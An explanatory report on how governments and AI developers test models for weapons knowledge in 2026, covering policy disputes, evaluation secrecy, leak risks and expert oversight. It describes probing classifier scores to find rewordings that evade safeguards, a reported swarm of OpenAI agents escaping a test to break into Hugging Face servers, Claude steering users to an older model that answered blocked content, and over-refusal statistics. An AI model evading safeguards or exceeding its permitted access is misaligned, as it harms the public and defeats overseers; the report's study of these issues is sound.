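In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic and three competitors contracts worth up to $200 million each. In renegotiations the following winter, Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to make "any lawful use" of Claude (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. A few days later, the Pentagon designated the company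 a supply chain risk.

The order covered the NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* quoted a retired Air Force general who said people across the government were already using Claude, including in classified settings.

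The courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's action. A judge in California temporarily blocked it in March, and in August a federal court there found it was unconstitutional retaliation. But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The status of the nuclear work is unclear. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA seems to have announced the result of the contract review. In an undated announcement about scientific projects with the Energy Department, Anthropic lists the classifier among past projects, which may mean only that the company had finished building it.

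The order wouldn't have switched the classifier off, because Anthropic runs it and it works whether or not the government uses Claude. The NNSA's continuing help is more vulnerable. Without it, Anthropic can't find out whether a new model reveals secret information, and the indicators will slowly go out of date. An official ordered to stop working with a company's technology may not want to argue that testing is an exception, even though the government would still have good reason to test a model it had stopped buying, since foreign governments and criminals can still use Claude.

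Anthropic was the NNSA's supplier as well as its partner in safety testing. According to Axios, the collaboration was partly meant to find ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments. That probably helped start the testing, because the government had its own reasons to bring the model into a secure facility. It also meant that a dispute over a sale could interrupt the testing.

### The US testing centre

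The Energy Department holds the nuclear secrets, but a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, does most of the US government's routine work with AI developers. President Biden's administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before public release. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

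CAISI assesses the risks of new models, develops tests and writes guidance. Companies take part voluntarily. The centre's budget is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. In April 2026 the administration appointed a director and dismissed them within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. ABC News reported in November that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

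Government testers don't rely on AI companies for income, as some private evaluators do, but their jobs depend on politicians. Some people think that officials closer to the president might get more attention and money, while critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. They can point out that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on individual AI systems, which led members of Congress to ask for an explanation in August. That doesn't prove interference, since a small office that keeps losing its director might stop publishing anyway.

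The centre still publishes some of its work. On 24 November it released a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such a guide could help outsiders judge how well a developer measured uplift, but it won't identify which models are dangerous.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate system for testing advanced models, focused mainly on hacking. The order instructs a small group of national security agencies to create a classified test of what a model can do in a cyberattack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer for access to such a model for up to 30 days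 before it goes to any "trusted partners", which are selected organisations, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that get a new model early.

Thirty days is much longer than the eight SecureBio had for GPT-5.5, but still too short for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. The larger limitation here is that a model could provide detailed information about nerve agents but score badly on hacking, and so might never qualify for the extra scrutiny.

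The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts, have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. But the Defense Department funds them, so they would be less independent of the Pentagon than of developers such as Anthropic.

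Outsiders know little about how the tests work in practice. The White House finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline. But it wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It still hadn't released the document by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

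The NSA has a large part in the programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wants access to all AI models but wouldn't say which companies were taking part. Agencies may also use the 30 days to test models on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but nobody outside can check this.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but those reasons don't apply to the list of subjects or the names of the participants. Government auditors can also test models without anyone's cooperation (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*), although they see only what an ordinary user would see.

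### Britain's place in the queue

The UK's AI Security Institute has usually tested important models before their release. It and the American centre, CAISI, have both worked unusually closely with Anthropic. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave government red teamers direct access to its classifiers' scores. A tester who reworded a request could see whether the score rose or fell, even if the classifier blocked both versions. During critical phases, Anthropic and the testers were in contact daily.

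Government testers find weaknesses faster when they can see a safeguard's scores. But an attacker on the internet sees only whether the model answers, so when testers break a safeguard using the scores, the developer learns what to fix but not how likely an outsider is to find the same gap.

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep them from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico, cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model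 to the institute.

The request was for a delay, and the institute may have received the models later. But a delay of even a few weeks can defeat the purpose, which is to find faults before users do, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. British testers cannot do that once a model is public. The White House also put the American centre ahead of the British institute, which has about eight times the money. The NSA and other agencies, which have far more resources, may have done the American tests instead of the centre, but they are less likely to tell anybody what they found.

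The episode suggests that the February order didn't end all government testing of Anthropic's models. The six months ran out in August, but in September US officials still wanted to be the first to examine Claude Opus 5.5. It is unknown whether anyone from the NNSA was among the testers.

A developer could protect itself by working with several governments, so that a quarrel with one doesn't end all its testing. The September request shows the limits of this approach while the leading developers are American. Developers have even less choice of government to work with on nuclear weapons risks, because British officials can't share American secrets with a company on their own authority.

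### DualChem

The American centre has a small budget, but it can do more by working with private companies. Its first joint test with Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, appeared on 28 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, chemistry, and Scale had the capacity to build the test.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates or similar expertise checked them. Scale says earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, like the earlier one about the overheating flask.

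Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They typically got half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Scale also compared the models' and experts' assessments of how serious each question was, and found large differences. The models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it.

Answering can be reasonable, because most people who ask ambiguous chemistry questions are chemists. It is more worrying that the models didn't seem to weigh risks against benefits. Scale's researchers expected them to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and less often in the opposite case, but found no such pattern. A developer could use that result, for instance by having its chemists write training examples that differ only in risk.

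DualChem is less informative about uplift. To measure uplift, CAISSI would need a comparison group like the one in the Amazon study as well as a list of questions.

Scale has kept the questions private, as SecureBio does with some of its own. Max Fenkell, who heads Scale's policy work, said the company could "easily" build similar tests in any other field the government cares about. The partnership began in February 2025, so the first test took 20 months. Reorganisations at the centre probably took up some of that time, and a second test might be quicker. But that is still longer than the nuclear project took to get from the first red teaming session to a working classifier.

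## How assessing dangerous knowledge can spread it

SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private so that developers can't train their models to pass. Tests about weapons also need protection because a good set of questions with correct answers would help anyone who wanted to make a weapon. To find out whether its model is dangerous, a developer has to gather knowledge that was scattered among books, laboratories and people's heads, and then keep it from leaking.

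Researchers call this kind of problem an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Three of Bostrom's types are relevant here. A data hazard is a specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that gives a capable person enough to work out the rest, as the idea of a fission bomb once did. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. An attacker has many possible methods to search through, and an expert who names the most worrying one shortens the search.

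*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples of attention hazards. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they considered the weapons useful, and developed its own. Decades later, American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme.

Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece does little harm while many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result. This is a problem for AI testing because specialists deliberately write questions about the points where amateurs get stuck, so a good test collects the hardest pieces in one place.

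*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) warns that a single well-meaning scientist can permanently release a technical hazard. Esvelt thought that even repeating a public hazard adds a little to the danger, so the paper gives no references for its paragraph about hazardous material online.

### What an assessment produces

An assessment can create five kinds of sensitive material. The table shows who usually ends up with each, though contracts vary.

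| Material | Staff specialist | Outside expert | Independent evaluator | Government partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Developer | Developer and expert | Evaluator | Agency; the developer may get an unclassified extract |
| Questions and answer keys | Developer | Developer, and the expert who wrote them | Evaluator; the developer's servers receive the questions | Agency; the developer may get examples |
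| Transcripts | Developer | Developer, and sometimes the expert | Evaluator and usually the developer | Agency, and the developer unless the test runs in a secure facility |
| Classifier training data | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, and the agency if it wrote examples |
| Access to an unguarded model | Staff with permission | Expert, for hours or days | Evaluator's testers, for days or weeks | Agency's testers, by agreement |

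A threat model may be only a few pages long, so someone could email it to the wrong person or remember it after leaving the company. It can be worth stealing even if it contains no technical secrets, because it shows which approaches experts take seriously and where most people fail.

An answer key can leak through a hacked computer or a careless publication, but it can also leak through a model. If a developer accidentally trains a model on a test, the model may later recite it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a case involving the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. Given one question from a simple science test, the model answered it and then wrote out the test's next questions in order, with the correct answers. This did no harm because the questions covered topics such as fog and telescopes, but if it had been a weapons test, any user of the model might have been able to obtain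 the answers.

Transcripts of a model's reasoning can expose test questions that researchers meant to keep private. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a science test with restricted access and deliberately avoided storing the questions. A search of the data before publication still found 5,669 matches for fragments of the test in 198 files, because the model had restated the questions while reasoning about them. In a test of dangerous knowledge, transcripts from a model without safeguards would also contain the dangerous answers.

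A developer might still want to show full transcripts to an outside evaluator, who could then check the developer's conclusions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests removing sensitive details that aren't essential to the result, limiting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, or relying on non-disclosure agreements. A non-disclosure agreement gives an honest tester a reason to be careful, but it doesn't prevent theft. Testers may also decide the public should see a transcript, and some experts have shared theirs with The New York Times.

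Classifier training data is probably less useful to a would-be poisoner, because most of it can consist of questions without answers. But the labels show which requests the developer wants to block, so a thief could learn how to phrase a request to avoid being blocked.

Someone with access to an unguarded model isn't limited to the questions that a specialist thought of. But testers normally use the model through the developer's servers and never get a copy, so the developer can record a session and end it. A thief is more likely to steal a tester's login than the model itself.

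### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that each person who holds some dangerous material has the same small chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, and that one person's leak has no effect on anyone else's. With *n* holders, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each holder's chance of leaking the material in a given year (*p*) is 0.5%, the chance of a leak that year is 2.5% with five holders, 22% with fifty, and over 99% with 1,000. Keeping the material for longer has the same effect as sharing it more widely, so the chance of a leak is also 22% if five people hold it for ten years.

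The 0.5% figure is invented, but security professionals reason the same way. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. Within weeks, there were reports that outsiders had gained access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, as saying, "It was bound to happen." Lindner thought that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access.

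The formula seems to favour a handful of staff over a crowd of consultants, but it leaves out how much each person holds. Suppose a test has 100 answers. Five staff specialists can each see all of them, while 50 outside experts have each written two and see no others. The consultants are about nine times as likely to have a leak somewhere. But a leak from a specialist loses 100 answers, and a leak from a consultant loses two:

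- staff: 5 × 0.5% × 100 = 2.5 answers lost a year, on average
- consultants: 50 × 0.5% × 2 = 0.5 answers lost a year, on average

By this measure the larger group is five times safer.

That advantage shrinks if all 50 consultants type their answers into the same website. If hackers have a 1% chance of breaking into the site each year, the overall chance of a leak rises only from 22% to 23%. But the chance of losing all 100 answers at once rises from almost nothing to 1%, and the average loss triples to about 1.5 answers a year.

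AI companies do share suppliers like this. Mercor, a start-up, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a data breach. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, free software for connecting to AI models, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. An extortion gang claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to unconfirmed reports, this included customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. Nothing suggests that the data concerned weapons, but a company that recruited weapons experts in the same way would run the same risk.

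The Mercor breach then contributed to the Mythos breach. The outsiders belonged to a private online forum, and one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group combined that member's login with details from the Mercor breach to work out where the model was. They reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the problem went beyond the contractor's systems.

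The login or the leaked details alone might not have been enough to gain access. A formula that treats leaks as separate events understates the danger when one leak makes the next more likely. The case is also evidence against outside testing, since the access came through an evaluator. However, Anthropic's own staff had exposed details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database before the launch.

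The harm a leak does also depends on what was taken, who took it and what they intend. A list of 50 subjects that worry experts might help a beginner choose one, but would be of little use to a state weapons programme. Learning one missing step could help the state programme greatly, even if a beginner could do nothing with it. The forum members seem to have been curious rather than malicious.

### Ways to limit the damage, and what they cost

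One defence is to split the knowledge by showing each expert only the questions about a single step. If one expert leaks, the attacker still has to work out the rest. But a plan can fail because two steps that work separately don't work together, and only someone who sees both will notice. Someone also has to combine the results. The developer therefore still needs some people who see more than one step, though it can keep that group small.

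Evaluators can also ask harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers often measure how much a model helps people make medicines or grow low-risk bacteria, and infer how much it would help with something worse. They also have legal reasons to do this, since a realistic study of AI help with weapons could accidentally break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The results are less certain, because a model may know the harmless procedure much better or worse than the dangerous one. Harmless questions also can't show whether the model would refuse dangerous ones.

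An evaluator can publish the structure of a question without its dangerous content. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how much sensitive biomedical detail a model reveals, has 24 core scenarios. Its public version replaces the restricted substances, quantities and procedures with placeholders, and comes with the marking scheme, the analysis software and the overall results. Readers can check whether the scoring makes sense, but not whether the original questions were as hard or as dangerous as they should have been.

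Invented data, like that used in the nuclear classifier project, protects users and secrets but is tidier than real conversations. A secure room protects the material better than any of these methods, but the engineers who have to fix the model usually can't enter it.

A secure enclave is a digital version of the room, a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip first issues a signed record of the software it is running, and the evaluator and the developer both check that it is the software they agreed on. The evaluator then puts in the questions, the developer puts in the model, and only the agreed results come out.

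This would keep the developer from seeing the evaluator's questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most proposals for secure tests protect the developer's model but not those questions. With an ordinary connection to a commercial model, the questions arrive on the developer's servers in readable form.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the first use of an enclave to test a company's private model with another organisation's private test, without either seeing the other's material. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was given questions from the unused reserve of a safety test called AILuminate, some of which concerned CBRN weapons and explosives. The encryption should add less than 5% to the computing work. The organisations involved spent far more effort on legal agreements and on checking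 each other's software.

The evaluators accepted that they still had to trust Google a good deal. Google owned the model and ran the cloud computers, and its services also verified the chip's signed record. Some of its software was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. The trial couldn't guarantee that the questions would stay hidden if Google tried to get them, as an enclave should in principle. The evaluators also had to rely on trustworthy staff at AVERI, the evaluation institute involved, who decrypted and marked the model's answers.

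An earlier trial shows that such work can sound more advanced than it is. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, tested a model supplied by Anthropic on private biology questions in under two hours. Trask and colleagues add that the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and that the test used five rows of data. The trial showed that the technology worked, but neither side risked exposing a real secret.

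### Hashed answer keys

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to publish a test without revealing the answers. The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always produces the same string, but a small change produces a completely different one, and there is no practical way to recover the text from the string. Websites store passwords this way. They compare the hash of what a user types with the hash on file, so they never need to keep the password.

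For example, a test might include the harmless question "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" The test's author publishes the question and the hash of "Ouagadougou". Anyone can then put the question to a model, hash its answer and check whether the two hashes match. A person who doesn't know the answer learns nothing from the published hash.

In Bricman's scheme, several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts hash their answers to those too. The auditor keeps only the questions that enough experts answered and whose hashed answers match. This removes bad questions without showing the auditor a readable answer.

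The weakness is that an attacker can hash one possible answer after another until a string matches. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function, which could take about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary computer processor. An honest tester with 322 questions, as many as in the Virology Capabilities Test, would need about five and a half hours. The table shows how long an attacker would need to try every possible answer to a single question.

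| Kind of answer | Possible answers | One core | 100 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| A capital city | About 195 | 3¼ hours | 2 minutes |
| All the correct statements out of ten | 1,023 | 17 hours | 11 minutes |
| A name from a list of 10,000 chemicals | 10,000 | 7 days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Ten random letters | 141 trillion | 270 million years | 2.7 million years |

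Hashing doesn't protect short answers, or long ones if an attacker can list the candidates. "Ouagadougou" has eleven letters, but an attacker could quickly find it by hashing the city names in an atlas. Bricman also has the experts combine each answer with its question before hashing it. This stops an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashes for every question, but not from attacking each question separately.

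AI makes the guessing easier. A model that rarely gets a question right on its first try may include the right answer among its 100 most likely guesses. An attacker could check all 100 in less than two hours on one processor core, and a match would identify the right answer. Publishing a hash of a secret nuclear figure would therefore let anyone with ten candidate values check in about ten minutes whether one is correct, which a former weapons scientist must not confirm.

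Bricman concluded that answers should be obscure but unambiguous, such as the standard name of a chemical. With hashing, even a small difference in spelling counts as wrong. This rules out most questions about why an experiment failed, since two good virologists would explain the same fault in different words. So hashing works for testing factual recall but is little use for testing the practical troubleshooting that matters most for uplift.

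Hashing the answers leaves the questions readable, and a published list of what experts consider dangerous is an attention hazard. Bricman suggested hiding the sensitive questions among decoys. But if only a tenth of the questions were sensitive, a model could in theory score 90% while missing every sensitive one, or score 10% by answering only those correctly. Hashing also can't stop a developer from lying about its model's score.

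SecureDNA, a later system for screening DNA orders, protects better against guessing. Companies that make DNA need to check orders against a list of hazards without showing anyone the order or seeing the list. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that plain hashes would fail because anyone could hash short sequences until one matched. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into each hash. The DNA company scrambles its sequence before sending it, so the computers that hold the key can apply the key without learning the sequence. Those computers also limit how many hashes anyone can request.

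In one version of the design, five servers each hold a share of the key, and three shares are needed to use it. If each server had an independent 0.5% chance of being hacked in a given period, the chance of three being hacked in the same period would be about one in 800,000. The shares also change regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so a thief can't gather enough of them over a longer time.

An evaluator could protect an answer key in the same way. If the servers allowed one guess per question per day, trying 10,000 chemical names would take 27 years, though an attacker could still find a yes-or-no answer in two days. Someone would also have to run the servers and stop attackers from opening hundreds of accounts, so people could no longer download the test and use it on their own.

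Other test designers mainly want to keep answers out of training data. *QuArch* (2025), a test about computer design, stores its answers in encrypted files that its software decrypts only during marking. This should prevent web scrapers from collecting the answers. A determined user could presumably still extract them, because the software must be able to decrypt them. The designers also hold back some questions, as SecureBio does.

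### Hare's objection

Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents the BBC programme AI Decoded, raised an objection in the BBC's March 2026 report on Anthropic's chemical weapons post. She asked whether it is "ever safe to use AI systems to handle sensitive chemicals and explosives information", as quoted by Sim in *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns*. She added that no treaty or other regulation covers this kind of work, and that it is "happening out of sight". The Jerusalem Post reported a warning that attempts to make models safer may expose them to more weapons data, even if the developer instructs them not to use it.

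The danger depends on which system receives the information. A classifier gives only a label or a score, so nobody can ask it for instructions. Training one requires examples of worrying questions but seldom correct answers. If someone stole the classifier, the theft would mainly weaken the safeguard, because the thief could test rewordings of a request on the stolen copy until the score dropped.

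The main model doesn't permanently learn anything from a test question, because it changes only when the developer trains it. Developers can train a model to refuse by showing it dangerous requests paired with refusals, which again doesn't require the dangerous answers. If a developer did train a model on weapons details and then told it not to reveal them, Hare would have a very good point, since anyone who got past the refusals would get the details.

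Dangerous knowledge is more likely to spread by accident, when old test transcripts end up in the training data for the next model. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Developers may not notice because, as *TRUCE* (2024) points out, test questions are hard to recognise among huge amounts of text. A developer can reduce the risk by storing weapons transcripts separately and deleting them on a fixed date.

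The rest of the knowledge can stay with the specialists if they are careful about what they write down. Suppose a model without safeguards describes a procedure with a mistake in the third step. A specialist who scores it four out of ten adds almost nothing to the record, but one who types in the correct step leaves a working recipe on the company's computers. The engineers would learn more from the correction, but they can usually manage with the score and a conversation.

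So hiring a weapons specialist doesn't have to teach the model anything about weapons. Hare's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because the treaties against chemical and biological weapons set no rules for how AI companies store transcripts, and outsiders can't check that the companies keep them out of training.

### When secrecy prevents checking

Too much caution can also be dangerous. In 2013 a team of scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and said that existing antitoxins didn't work against it. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could copy it, and the journal agreed because there seemed to be no treatment. According to Lewis and colleagues, other laboratories then tested the bacteria themselves and found that the toxin was less unusual than the first team had thought and that an existing antitoxin did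 neutralise it. Withholding the sequence had limited how many people could discover the mistake or work on a treatment.

The public is in the same position when an AI developer says "we tested this and it is safe, but the details are too dangerous to publish." The claim may be true, but it may also rest on badly written questions, a weak attempt to draw out what the model knows, or the deliberate omission of an unwelcome result. *TRUCE* recommends that an auditor be able to check the quality of a private test, because private tests can be badly designed.

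*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information can become a cover for "selective opacity". It proposes that a committee decide what to withhold in each case. The members would include the study's leader, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. They would sign a public log recording what kinds of material they had withheld and when they would reconsider. Readers couldn't see the dangerous details, but would know that they existed and whom to ask about them.

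*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out four levels of disclosure for outside assessments: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A contract could give the evaluator control of the text, as SecureBio's rules do. It could also let the developer block the findings, as long as the purpose and dates of the work were made public so that readers would notice that a report was missing.

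Each extra person who checks the material could also leak it. In the simple model, adding one outside expert to a group of five raises the yearly chance of a leak from 2.5% to 3%. It seems reasonable to accept that added risk to find out whether the other five are right.

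## Who decides when the expert objects

An expert can warn a developer that a model is dangerous, but the developer's executives usually decide whether to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety rules in force when the company released GPT-5 that August, a staff panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or their appointee then decides and can accept whatever risk remains. A board committee can ask for information, and the board can reverse the decision.

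An expert's objection might not stop a release, even if everyone involved acts in good faith. Suppose a virologist on the staff grades 50 answers from an unreleased model and thinks that six would really help a novice. The virologist's manager might report only the average score, which the six dangerous answers barely change. The advisory group might agree that the answers are dangerous but expect the classifiers to block them. The chief executive might accept the risk because a rival is about to launch, and the board might never ask about it.

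If each of four people passes the warning on without weakening it 80% of the time, it gets past all four intact only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the virologist can also write directly to the board's committee, and that route works 80% of the time, the chance that the warning arrives by at least one route rises to 88%. These figures are invented, and the second route would help less if everyone at the top wanted the launch, but it takes almost no effort to set up.

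### GPT-5's risk rating

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on how OpenAI had handled internal warnings about GPT-5. According to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI rated the model high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding troubling answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would hinder health researchers.

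Pearl (2026) noted in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that the Journal's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. These sources said hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Experts in biology and terrorism later read the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but didn't tell the authorities, and no law required it to.

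OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. It said it tests its models before release, designs them to refuse harmful requests, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. It also said it contacts law enforcement when it judges a threat credible.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to lower the rating. In its safety report on GPT-5, it called the high rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Further tests could have justified a change, and Hong and colleagues later found no significant benefit to novices in a laboratory trial of models from the same period. But the answers that employees kept finding are evidence against lowering the rating. It is unclear who lowered it, what evidence they used, or whether the company's own biologists agreed. A dated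 note of the reasons, with any dissent attached, would let a director or an auditor check such a decision later.

The executives' wish for fewer refusals is also defensible. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most dangerous prompts in the BioTIER test, failed to answer nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. A biologist can estimate how much harm a bad answer might do, but has no special authority on how many medical researchers a company should frustrate to prevent it. The objection to letting executives make that trade-off is that their company earns more from a model that answers more, while most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

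### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A specialist who is overruled may want to talk to someone outside the company. On 1 October 2026, the Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. The dispute seems to have been about monitoring AI systems, not weapons, but a weapons specialist at OpenAI would work under the same management.

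OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

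The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident that July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

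According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), safety researchers fired by OpenAI addressed a letter to three oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Members of these bodies are among the people who should hear a warning before a release. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that were normal until the week of the dismissals.

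Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. A developer has good reason to control what its staff share, especially if they handle transcripts about weapons. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who was right, because cautious staff will say very little if they don't know what they may tell an evaluator. A developer could make staff less afraid to talk by agreeing with the evaluator in advance and in writing on what they may discuss and who settles doubtful cases.

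### What David Relman couldn't say

Outside experts have no job at the company to lose if they object, but confidentiality agreements can limit what they disclose. An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its public release. One evening in summer 2025, the chatbot laid out a plan for a biological attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," Relman said in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. The company added some safeguards after the testing, but Relman thought they were insufficient. He declined to name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

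Relman's warning reached the company and changed the product, but he apparently had no way to insist on a better fix. The public learned only that an unnamed company had a model whose safeguards an expert considered too weak. A regulator can't investigate with so little information, and a hospital choosing a chatbot can't avoid the product. The company may have had a good answer, such as another layer of protection that Relman hadn't seen, but it can't publicly defend a product that hasn't been named.

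The agreement seems to have protected the wrong information. Relman himself didn't want the newspaper to name the pathogen or print any other detail that might give an attacker ideas. A contract could keep those details secret and still let the expert say which company's model had failed and whether the fix was adequate. SecureBio has terms much like these, and it published the finding that led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra.

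A company that accepts an expert's advice may still apply it narrowly. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to block discussion of a particular threat to agriculture. When reporters asked Claude about the threat, it refused but suggested switching to an earlier version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said the suggestion was deliberate, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. That may be true on average, but this older model gave the answer the new filter was supposed to block.

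### Payment by the company under test

An expert's warning can also go unrecorded. Evaluators who want to be hired again have a reason to understate a worrying result or leave out a test that would probably go badly, and they may not notice themselves doing it.

A developer that chooses its evaluators can get biased findings even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten honest organisations could evaluate a model, and three would call it safe. If the developer tries them in turn and rehires only those whose judgement it finds reasonable, it will end up with the three most lenient. Their agreement looks like strong evidence to anyone who doesn't know about the other seven.

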